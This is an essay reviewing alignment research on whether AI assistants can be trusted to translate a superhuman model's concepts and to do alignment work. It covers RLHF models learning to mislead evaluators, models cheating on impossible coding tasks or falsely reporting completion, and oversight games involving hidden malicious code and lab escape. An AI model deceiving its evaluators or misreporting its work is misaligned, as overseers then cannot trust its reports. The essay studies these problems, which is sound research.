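Suppose assistants deliver 1,000 translations, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they can see. The table compares a case where they can see all 50 errors with one where they can see only 25.

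| | All 50 errors visible | 25 visible, 25 invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first review | 40 | 20 |
| Left after the first review | 10 | 30 |
| Left after a second review | 2 | 26 |
| Left after many reviews | 0 | 25 |

More review of the same kind solves the problem in the first case but barely helps in the second, and the reviewers might not know which case they are in. If they measured their 80% success rate on planted errors and then caught 20 real ones, they would estimate a total of 25 errors, with 5 left. In fact 30 would be left, and the assistants would look better than in the first case because the reviewers had found fewer mistakes.

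Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could contain many errors of this kind. They assume that the AI agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work and ask whether people could still become confident in a dangerous system. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is not scheming. They think this estimate could be badly wrong because alignment research contains many *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criterion for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. People can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without a clear criterion, but it is much harder for them to judge what a test of a model's honesty implies about its behaviour in a new situation.

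Researchers have to judge whether a very capable system is aligned from indirect evidence, such as its answers on an honesty test, because measuring alignment directly would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm and seeing what it did. They must also judge how relevant that evidence is. Physicists once made similar errors of judgement, for example about the ether that was supposed to carry light, and later experiments corrected them. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a laboratory to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues arrive at the same problem with iteration as Wentworth, but their argument doesn't depend on the people in charge being ignorant.

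Human researchers make undetected errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect those of AI agents to be harder to spot:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. One might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the test was for.
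- Agents that share weights, data and training methods are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between the results become hard to trace.
- Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow, including ones that use concepts or whole ontologies unlike ours.

The last reason is a particular problem for deferral, because the assistants' argument for their translation might itself need translating. Bowkis and colleagues expect something like this to happen gradually, as the agents' safety assessments drift towards unfamiliar concepts.

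Even correct results can mislead people who combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they fail together, so anyone who treats them as independent will be overconfident. Similarly, if assistants produce 1,000 translations with one interpretability method, all of them may share that method's faults.

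Current models show some signs of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by the models' developers on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These cases show that agents sometimes present false work as real when they can't do the task, but they are not evidence of undetectable errors, because people caught them.

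Training agents on easier tasks, as Carlsmith suggests, might help, but researchers can't confirm that the skill carries over to harder tasks without judging the agents' work on them or having a good theory of how models generalise. Researchers could also break a hard task into parts that people can judge. Some parts will still be hard to judge, and existing methods for combining the parts are unsatisfactory when their uncertainties are correlated.

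Bowkis and colleagues describe what could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Their argument seems strongest for overall verdicts, such as that a system is safe to release, and weaker for a single translation that researchers can test by experiment. A laboratory could limit its assistants to testable translations, but it would then need another way to decide whether it had translated everything that matters.

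### When training rewards approval

Some direct evidence supports the claim that training on approval hides errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing programs. The training used automatic scores meant to resemble human ratings instead of live ones. The reading task had two versions of the score, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. People then judged the models' work and had up to 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program.

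| Task and training score | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became little or no more accurate, but people approved of them more often. Each reading question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not putting in less effort. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

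Wen and colleagues also tested a kind of probe that had been nearly perfect at detecting faults other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. On Wen and colleagues' own models, it did little better than chance. So it would be risky to rely on the reviewers' 80% in the example above if they had measured it on planted errors.

These were small models by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models misled people far less often. This is encouraging for translations that an experiment can check, but it doesn't help where approval is the only available reward.

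### Help from critics and debaters

People might judge better with AI help. In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that some of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That approach stops working once the model knows everything the people judging it know.

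They then ran their own study with 192 people and questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Each participant had one question that the model had originally answered wrongly. Participants got the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, and in 20 of the 72 the model had changed its answer during the conversation. Showing people arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong.

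Other researchers have AI systems look for the errors. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models write critiques of answers, and McAleese and colleagues later used critic models to find bugs in programs. Wen and colleagues note that, apart from the 2022 critiques, most work on AI assistance for evaluators had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks a winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer reading questions. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage, debate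 did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, chosen so that about half of the people began with a false general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so debate helped people correct false beliefs. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI expert argued for an assigned answer. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which still left about a third of the group decisions wrong.

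AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. When a panel of seven copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A laboratory that wants several assistants to check a translation should therefore use different models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about AI judges, at least when they use debate to assign rewards during training.

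A different hope is that a strong model can learn from a weak judge without copying the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues studied this, which they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in 2023 by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. A strong model may be able to ignore errors that look random, but it is less clear that it would ignore systematic errors, such as the mistaken "in the vault" labels in ARC's example, because these are a pattern it can learn too. Researchers can measure success only on tasks where they have the correct labels.

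### A widening gap

In these experiments the judge and the AI system differ by some roughly fixed amount. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the difference grows. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to catch or resist a more capable opponent. From the results, they gave each model ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard's rating at a game is G and its opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

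p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A model's rating at a particular game can differ from its general ability. In debate, more capable judges won more often, but more capable debaters did not. In a game where the opponent had to hide malicious code in a program, the opponent's ability mattered more than the guard's.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how often a chain of oversight would succeed, with a trusted model checking a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% with malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory. These rates were lower for stronger systems. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time.

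The games are crude, because the models were told to play a part and the malicious code was often obvious to people. The percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that the method of checking matters a lot and that a method that works across a small gap may fail across a large one.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics offers the best example of people checking work they could not have produced. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. Many of the proofs also came in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians can accept such a proof without trusting the model or following its reasoning.

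The checker's value is clearest where it is missing. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain problems.

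A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement matches what they meant. For example, according to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone formalises it and forgets the word "positive", then a = 0 and b = c = 1 is a solution, and Lean will accept a disproof of the formal statement. The risk is greater if an AI system writes the formal statement as well as the proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its model formalised the arguments for ten earlier results in Lean.

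Mathematicians can usually catch such a slip because the statement is far shorter than the proof and uses concepts they already understand. A commenter on Wentworth's essay made a related point about interactive proofs, which let a weak verifier check the claims of a much stronger prover by asking it questions. Wentworth replied that computer scientists start from a formally specified problem, but outsourcing usually fails in practice because the specification doesn't match what the client wanted or the client hasn't managed to communicate it.

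To use a proof checker on a translation, someone would have to state formally what makes the translation correct, which ARC could not do. Some partial conditions can be stated formally, though. A program could prove that a map between two models has the least possible disagreement by de Blanc's measure, or that two agents satisfy the conditions in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. People would still have to decide whether the translation preserves what they care about. In de Blanc's corridor, a proof that his program had found the best map would not establish whether the new middle square should count as the old third one.

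## Does trusting an assistant require the problem to be solved already?

When people can check a translation for themselves, it matters little what they think of the assistant that produced it. When they can't, they have to take its word, and critics argue that this makes deferral circular. Their argument goes as follows:

1. To rely on an assistant's translation, people must know that the assistant's words mean what their own words do.
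2. To know that, they must find out which of the assistant's concepts correspond to theirs, which is ontology identification for the assistant.
3. So people must solve ontology identification before they can leave it to an assistant.

Suppose an assistant studies the SmartVault's predictor and reports that a certain feature means "the diamond is safe". If the assistant counts every situation in which nobody will report a theft as "safe", its report could be true in its own terms even though the diamond is gone. People could ask what the assistant means by "safe", but they would have to interpret that answer too.

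Each step is slightly overstated. People are seldom certain what someone else means, and usually act on good evidence instead. They also need this evidence only for the words they rely on. For example, if Lean accepts an assistant's proof, it doesn't matter what the assistant understands by "triangle".

People don't always have to map someone's concepts to find out what they mean. When a stranger gives us directions, we assume that "left" means left because the stranger uses the word as we do, has a brain like ours, and learned the word in much the same way. With an AI system, we have to rely more on how it uses the word. But usage alone is weak evidence that the system means what we mean, because ARC's human simulator would use "in the vault" correctly in every case people can judge.

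Finding our concepts in the assistant is also a different task from finding them in the superhuman system it will study, and it may be much easier, because the assistant is less capable and has probably learned from human writing. Deferral would be circular only if people had to solve the problem for the superhuman system before they could solve it for the assistant, and the argument doesn't show that they do. It does show that assistants can't do all the work, since people need some evidence of what the first assistant means from a source other than the assistant itself.

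### Concepts about the world and concepts about oneself

If an assistant's concepts are close to ours, ordinary evidence may be enough to justify trusting it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) says that whether AI systems will share our concepts is his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As Wentworth understands him, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to think in fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. A faithful translation of a human concept might then be too long to fit inside the system, and instructing the system would fail, as would most ways of interpreting it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly right, most human concepts have fairly short translations and these methods could work. Wentworth gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky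 is basically right.

Yudkowsky's comment on the post is less sweeping. He would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI system. He expects larger differences from human concepts in those about possible actions, and much larger ones in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. One example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a feature of the environment, and a system with nothing like effort might sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. When someone asked for more examples, the reply gave "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Another participant disputed "marriage", since a priest may hold after an annulment that a couple were never married, while other people say they were.

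Wentworth adds that human values are often reflective, because people care about how they feel and about having some control over their futures. A former MIRI researcher recalls that Yudkowsky was once the more optimistic of the two about ontology identification. He thought progress in AI would probably solve it along the way, because carbon atoms in a diamond are a stable concept. This view is compatible with Wentworth's point, since "diamond" is not a reflective concept.

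The distinction is a problem for anyone who trusts an assistant because it seems to share our concepts. An assistant could have our concept of a diamond without having our concept of a faithful explanation, or of what somebody meant by a question. Evidence that it understands "electron" is therefore weak evidence that it understands "faithful". The assistant needs the concept of a diamond to find one in the predictor, but it also needs the other two concepts to report honestly that it has found what we were asking about.

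However, an assistant may not need to share reflective concepts the way two people do. One commenter expects any system that predicts people well to represent their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Wentworth made a similar point about "easy to understand" when he returned to the discussion a year and a half later. He thought an AI system might well have a concept of what humans find easy, but would use it very differently from the way we do. An assistant that can predict which explanations people will understand could be helpful even if nothing feels difficult to it, though it may not use this ability to inform people.

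### Being able to translate, and having a reason to

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that language models can already talk about human affairs, so a superhuman system could surely understand human concepts, and the only question would be whether its goals would lead it to act on them. Wentworth replied with an imaginary AI system that models the world as quantum fields. Its model includes people in full detail, and so in some sense includes their concepts. But the system doesn't use those concepts in its reasoning, so anyone giving it a human goal would have to specify the goal in terms of quantum fields.

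The commenter answered that the system could switch ontologies when it needed to, just as a physicist solves a mechanics exercise without thinking about relativity. It could then translate for us. Wentworth asked why it would do that when it could instead simulate the consequences of each sound its speaker could make and choose the sounds that led to its target outcome. To pass an exam, it might predict which answers the grader would mark as correct, without considering what the questions meant. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and said that his own best guess did not conflict with the commenter's.

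The commenter asked why it matters whether the system uses our concepts if it performs just as well without them. Wentworth answered that it performs well according to its own understanding of the goal. For example, people might ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. The system's idea of "accept" could match theirs in every familiar situation but differ in unfamiliar ones.

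Another participant described how this might happen. Researchers train the quantum system until it matches a philosopher's judgements perfectly, but it might have learned to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, or the contents of one piece of a computer's memory. When the philosopher leaves the room, the system keeps predicting the sound waves there, which no longer have anything to do with philosophy. Someone with a background in machine learning replied that this is the familiar problem of generalisation, and that a person could always be present. It seems to be the same problem, but a person's presence would not help in the SmartVault if the camera fools that person.

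People can test whether an assistant is able to translate, but one that merely predicts what its examiners will accept, like ARC's human simulator, will pass the same tests. So people also need evidence of why the assistant gives the answers it does.

Even a willing assistant would have to decide what our concepts are. One commenter compares people to a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat "wants" its sensor, the room, or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and we can't tell which from its behaviour. A superhuman system might face a similar choice about us. This is less of an obstacle for present assistants because people, unlike a thermostat, can answer questions about what they mean.

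### Track records and narrow assistants

People often trust human experts because of their track records. An assistant can build a track record too, if the truth eventually comes out. When the owners of the SmartVault next take the diamond to a jeweller, they will learn whether the assistant was right to call it safe. Such a record is better evidence than tests that people can mark immediately, because it includes cases in which everyone was fooled at the time. But it can come too late to prevent the harm, and it will never cover questions whose answers never come out, such as whether a person was content.

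The comparison with human experts also has limits. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can trust results they have not replicated because other people can scrutinise the work and hold its authors responsible. She thinks people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them in this sense, because nobody can hold an AI system responsible. I doubt this matters much here. A laboratory could let rival systems challenge an assistant's reports, compare the reports with what happened later, and retrain or withdraw an assistant that had misled people. These measures would do much of what accountability does for science, though only for errors that someone discovers.

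Using narrower assistants also reduces the trust needed. Suppose an assistant only proposes features to look at and experiments to run on them, and people interpret the results. It has to share our understanding of "layer" and "activation" but not of "theft". If its report depends on 10 terms, each with an independent 99% chance of meaning what people think it means, the chance that all 10 do is about 90%. With 200 terms, the chance falls to about 13%.

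This seems a good way to begin, but people still have to do the interpretation, and deferral is attractive largely because they expect that work to be too hard.

### Passing trust along a chain

People could also build up trust in stages. They would check a modestly capable assistant themselves, then use it to start a chain of oversight like the one Engels and colleagues modelled, ending with an assistant strong enough to map the superhuman system. No assistant would have to evaluate a system very different from itself.

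Suppose the chain has 20 handovers and each preserves meaning with probability 0.98. If failures are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one chain in three fails somewhere. To get the whole chain to 95%, each handover would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. And 0.98 is only an example. If the last ten handovers are harder, as Engels and colleagues' results suggest they might be, and succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 49% of the time.

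Failures may not be independent, but dependence does not always make the chain less reliable. If all 20 handovers share one possible flaw and so fail together or not at all, the chain succeeds 98% of the time. If no chain ever has more than one failure, it succeeds 60% of the time. Every other case falls between these figures.

The bigger danger is that whatever causes a failure also stops the check from catching it. The table shows what happens if a laboratory checks each handover by some outside means and repairs every failure it finds.

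| Outside checks at each handover | Failures left per handover | Chance that the whole chain preserves meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% |
| One check that catches 90% of failures | 0.2% | 96% |
| Two independent checks of this kind | 0.02% | 99.6% |
| One check that misses half of all failures entirely and catches 90% of the rest | 1.1% | 80% |
| Two checks with the same blind spot, otherwise independent | 1.01% | 82% |

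Good outside checks make a long chain quite reliable, unless they miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect similar agents to do this, so a check by a copy of the assistant would be worth much less than an experiment.

Meaning may also drift gradually, whereas the calculation assumes that each handover either preserves it or loses it. If each assistant's concept of theft differs from its predecessor's in 1% of cases, every handover might pass inspection, yet after 20 handovers the last concept could differ from the first in up to 20% of cases. To catch this, someone has to compare later assistants' concepts with the original human one as well as with their predecessors', which becomes harder as the cases get stranger.

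Wentworth's overall view of outsourcing is roughly what one would expect from these numbers. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he sees a real chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, but he doesn't expect it to usually work.

### What a perfectly safe step would imply

A chain would be far more reliable if each step came with a guarantee. Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles explore what such a guarantee would imply in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report. They consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of *easy* cases that people can recognise and answer perfectly. An automated ontology identifier is a procedure that takes labelled easy cases and a predictor, and produces a reporter. It must meet two conditions:

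- **Safety:** the reporter never answers yes when the right answer is no, though it may answer no when the right answer is yes.
- **Generalisation:** the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Each condition is trivial to meet alone, since a reporter that always answers no is safe and one that always answers yes generalises. Together, they imply that a finite set of easy labels can lead to the right answer in every case. Suppose there are 400 cases outside the easy set in which the right answer is yes. The procedure finds a reporter that answers yes in at least one of them. Because the reporter is safe, this answer must be right, so people can add the case to their labelled data and run the procedure again. After at most 400 rounds, the reporters between them answer yes wherever yes is right and no everywhere else. The argument assumes that people can always find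 another predictor whose internal state contains the information needed for the next round.

Flint and colleagues find this hard to believe, because how people extend a concept depends on what they want it for. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the necessary licence. The organisers could sensibly have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose according to their goals.

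A stranger example from the comments is surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To handle both cases correctly, a procedure would seem to need information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds, but its training data consists only of answers to plain factual questions about familiar cases. Flint and colleagues suspect that no such procedure exists, but they looked for a proof and did not find one.

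The most convincing objection is that the argument begins with only cases in which the question has a definite answer, but ends up including cases like the mirrored dog, where people might have to decide what they meant by "healthy". The result is less strange without those cases. ARC was worried about cases with a definite answer, such as a theft that fools every camera but is still clearly a theft. One commenter suggests letting the reporter answer "ambiguous", so that the SmartVault could choose only plans that get a clear yes. Flint and colleagues reply that recognising an ambiguous case can require knowledge of our values. For example, someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would see nothing odd about the mirrored dog.

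They reply similarly to the suggestion that the reporter should refuse any case unlike its training data. A dog lying in a new position is also unlike the training data, and nobody would want the reporter to refuse that case, so the reporter has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't.

Several commenters object that repeating a procedure cannot create information that the labels lack. Flint and colleagues agree, but point out that many rounds might extract information the labels already contain, and nobody knows how much that is. One commenter imagines two worlds with the same easy labels but different right answers in some further case. A safe reporter would have to answer no in both, because it couldn't tell which world it was in. Flint and colleagues reply that this reasoning would also make ordinary learning impossible, since labelled photographs of cats and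 dogs never fully settle what the person labelling them had in mind. The commenter's argument seems stronger, because the two worlds rule out a guarantee, and an ordinary image classifier works well without one.

The generalisation condition may also be too weak. A procedure for classifying essays could keep meeting it forever by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay each time, without ever reaching a hard case. Flint and colleagues accept that the condition should probably require progress on some share of the remaining cases.

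If the guarantee is even slightly imperfect, repeating the procedure compounds the errors. One commenter imagines a procedure that adds one case per round and is wrong about one new case in 1,024. After about 524,000 rounds, the chance that every label is right is less than 10⁻²²². Flint and colleagues propose accepting a yes only when several reporters, each trained on different sensors, agree, but reporters, like assistants, can share mistakes. Another participant thinks the whole paradox comes from treating a reporter's guesses as equal to the original labels. If confidence falls with each step away from what people labelled, a small set of easy cases no longer leads to certainty about everything.

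### A sound starting point

The puzzle is a problem for anyone who hopes to give an assistant labelled examples and leave it alone, but people have more than labels to go on. Flint and colleagues note that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone has understood, though not by treating that person as a black box. They also think people could come to understand a model piece by piece even if no automatic procedure exists. They accept that a person might trust an uploaded human mind to extend the concept of diamond to a new physics, because the person and the upload would share values.

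I conclude that trusting an assistant does not require ontology identification to be solved already. People can establish what an early assistant means by "activation", or even "diamond", through experiments and later discoveries, without first understanding a superhuman system. They can then use that assistant to study a slightly stronger one, provided they keep bringing in evidence from outside the chain of assistants.

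The circle would become vicious if all the evidence about what an assistant meant came from that assistant or from others built like it. A laboratory could end up in this position without deciding to, by dropping outside checks as they became slower and harder to interpret. The risk is greatest for concepts such as contentment or a faithful explanation, which have few outside checks to begin with. The circularity argument is therefore a much stronger objection to doing nothing now than to building assistants carefully, because without work now, nobody would have established what the first assistant meant. ARC argues, however, that even trustworthy assistants might not be enough.

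## Would honest and able assistants be enough?

ARC argues that honest and able assistants might not be enough, starting from the assumption most favourable to deferral. Christiano and colleagues suppose that some method, such as debate or splitting research into steps small enough for people to judge, produces assistants that do science well and report their results as honestly as they can. They don't claim that any such method works. After spending some time looking for obstacles to these methods, Christiano came to think that the most severe ones would remain even if the methods succeeded.

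The argument is structured as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter, the part of the SmartVault's AI that answers questions about the diamond. A *breaker* then describes a plausible, though not necessarily likely, world in which this training would produce a reporter that misleads people. If the builder can't find anything wrong with the breaker's world, the method has failed and the builder must propose another.

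Before adding assistants, the builder tries to get better labels from people alone. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another, who watches the footage. The operator then labels the case, knowing what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would get this case wrong, so training would discourage it. But a reporter that checked all 100 weaknesses would match the operator's labels while still being a human simulator, one that imitates an unusually thorough human. It would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

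### Assistants that speed up science

The builder's next proposal is to have assistants teach people about transistors and everything else the predictor knows that people don't. ARC calls this "doing science", a term that covers every ordinary way people improve their understanding, from reading a book to running an experiment. Assistants could make this much faster. People could then stage attacks that exploit the new facts and label those cases correctly. If human knowledge kept pace with the predictor's, a reporter that imitated humans would no longer miss anything the predictor knew.

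The breaker answers that human knowledge may not keep pace with the predictor's. The predictor learns by *gradient descent*, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Each change only has to improve the predictions, whereas people improve their understanding in steps that make sense to them. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should need the same resources to reach a given piece of knowledge, and for some kinds of knowledge gradient descent could need far fewer.

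ARC illustrates this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold. A more powerful successor would only have to get the shapes right, while a model that could also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does might cost significantly more to train. Biology might one day consist largely of predictors that nobody understands much about, except that they are accurate. ARC offers no measurements to support its intuition about training costs.

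### A budget of 110

The amount of computation matters because ARC wants a *competitive* solution, in which a system with an honest reporter needs only a little more computation than the same system without one. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, training assistants that can explain everything it knows takes 500, and the budget is 110. That leaves 10 units for the assistants, which is enough to explain 2% of the predictor's knowledge if every part takes the same amount of computation to explain.

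| Total budget | Left for explaining | Share explained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 2% | 98% |
| 200 | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| 350 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 600 | 500 | 100% | 0% |

At a budget of 110, people would still not know 98% of what the predictor has learned beyond human knowledge, even though every assistant was honest and did its best.

Some facts are probably much easier to explain than others, so the first 10 units might cover a larger share than this. If the share explained grew with the square root of the spending, they would cover about 14%. But that may not help the diamond's owners. If a plan that exploits an unexplained fact produces better-looking footage than real protection does, the SmartVault's search will favour it, whether the unexplained facts make up 98% of the total or 5%.

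A laboratory could use less of its budget by explaining only the facts relevant to the diamond, if it knew which ones those were. It could also share explanations, such as how transistors fail, with everyone whose predictor has learned the same thing. If 50 predictors had the same knowledge, the 500 units would come to 10 each. ARC's counterexample doesn't account for sharing. But sharing would help least with the most advanced predictor, which knows things that no other system has learned yet.

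### Adopting the predictor's knowledge directly

If gradient descent is the cheaper way to learn about the world, perhaps people could use it to improve their own model. In *imitative generalization*, a computer searches over possible changes to the human model of the world and picks the one that lets people, with help from assistants, make the best predictions. Christiano and colleagues describe this in words, but one natural way to write it is that the search looks for the change z with the highest

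score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the change. In each case i, xᵢ is what people see beforehand, yᵢ is what happens next, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give to yᵢ after adopting the change. The hope is that the winning change adds what people lack, such as a better account of transistors, and leaves the meanings of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. People could then label the difficult cases themselves. ARC considers this method even more speculative than the ones for training honest assistants, but again assumes that it works.

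The breaker replies that the model with the best predictions may contain no node for a diamond, since the score does not directly reward keeping one. People might find a world model without diamonds implausible, which would lower P(z), but that penalty applies only once, while better predictions raise the score in every case. If the penalty is 1,000 points and the model gains 0.01 points per case, the gain overtakes the penalty after 100,000 cases. People who adopted this model would predict the footage very well but not know how to answer a question about the diamond. It could be even worse if a node called "diamond" survived but its meaning changed without anyone noticing.

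This problem arises only because the budget is limited. A laboratory that could use all 600 units wouldn't need to adopt a finished model all at once. Its assistants could explain the new knowledge step by step, and people could keep track of what happened to the concept of "diamond".

### Knowing the right answer on sight

ARC thought people might still be able to understand the predictor's model once they had it, even if they could never have discovered it through science. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the code unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but people who had the code and could watch it run might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to everyday things. Once someone found the right correspondence,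 it might be obvious.

Something like this happened when researchers tried "mine" and "yours" as labels for the Othello network, but they could check the result against the true board.

If people could recognise the right correspondence, they could turn their test for it into a score for training the reporter. ARC therefore wants an account of how they would recognise it, for any model the breaker might give them. The account only needs to show that a team of people and assistants could carry out the procedure given enough time, even if nobody does so in practice. ARC had no such account in 2021, so the people in its story, even with all their honest assistants, had a model that made excellent predictions but still did not know how to use it to answer questions about diamonds.

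Code-breaking gives some idea of when an obvious answer deserves trust. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. With around 30 letters of ciphertext, usually only one key produces sensible English, so anyone who finds such a key can be fairly sure it is right. But if the key is random and as long as the message, every possible message of that length has a key that produces it from the ciphertext, so getting sensible English is no evidence that the key is right.

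A short translation that passes many checks is like the substitution key. ARC's hardest cases are closer to the long random key, because the correct translation in them is more complicated than the predictor. A reporter allowed to be that complicated could easily make up whatever structure people hoped to find. People would then have to choose between several translations that all looked right, perhaps by comparing how they explain different parts of the model. ARC says a full definition of those checks would be a plausible solution to the whole problem.

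### Must explaining cost more than predicting?

In the later *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center's central conjecture is that finding an explanation for a model's behaviour takes no more computation than finding and running the model. One reason to hope so is that the explanation might be no larger than the model. If GPT-3 can link "happy" to "smile" with 175 billion parameters, perhaps an explanation of the link needs no more than that. A computer could then perhaps search for the explanation while training the model.

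This is too simple for some cases. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that fit in perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation for some regularity in it might be a particular pattern of 250 cells, which is larger than the rules. Such a pattern matters only if it often appears by chance as the game runs, so a search that used as much computing power as the game should also find it. That is why the conjecture includes the computation needed to run the model. ARC had neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

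Even if the conjecture is true, the 2021 counterexample remains, because the conjecture concerns explanations that a computer can use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects explanations that people can understand to be significantly harder to find. In the example above, a computer might need 10 units to find a usable explanation of the predictor, while assistants would still need 500 to teach people the same things. ARC's newer approach tries to work without the human understanding that assistants were supposed to provide in the 2021 approach.

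David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that even explanations meant for computers will take little compute to find. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A program that looks for good explanations might try to connect these facts by rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. If the program keeps pursuing explanations that the model never learned, the search could take arbitrarily more resources than training did, and might never reach the facts that reveal a deception.

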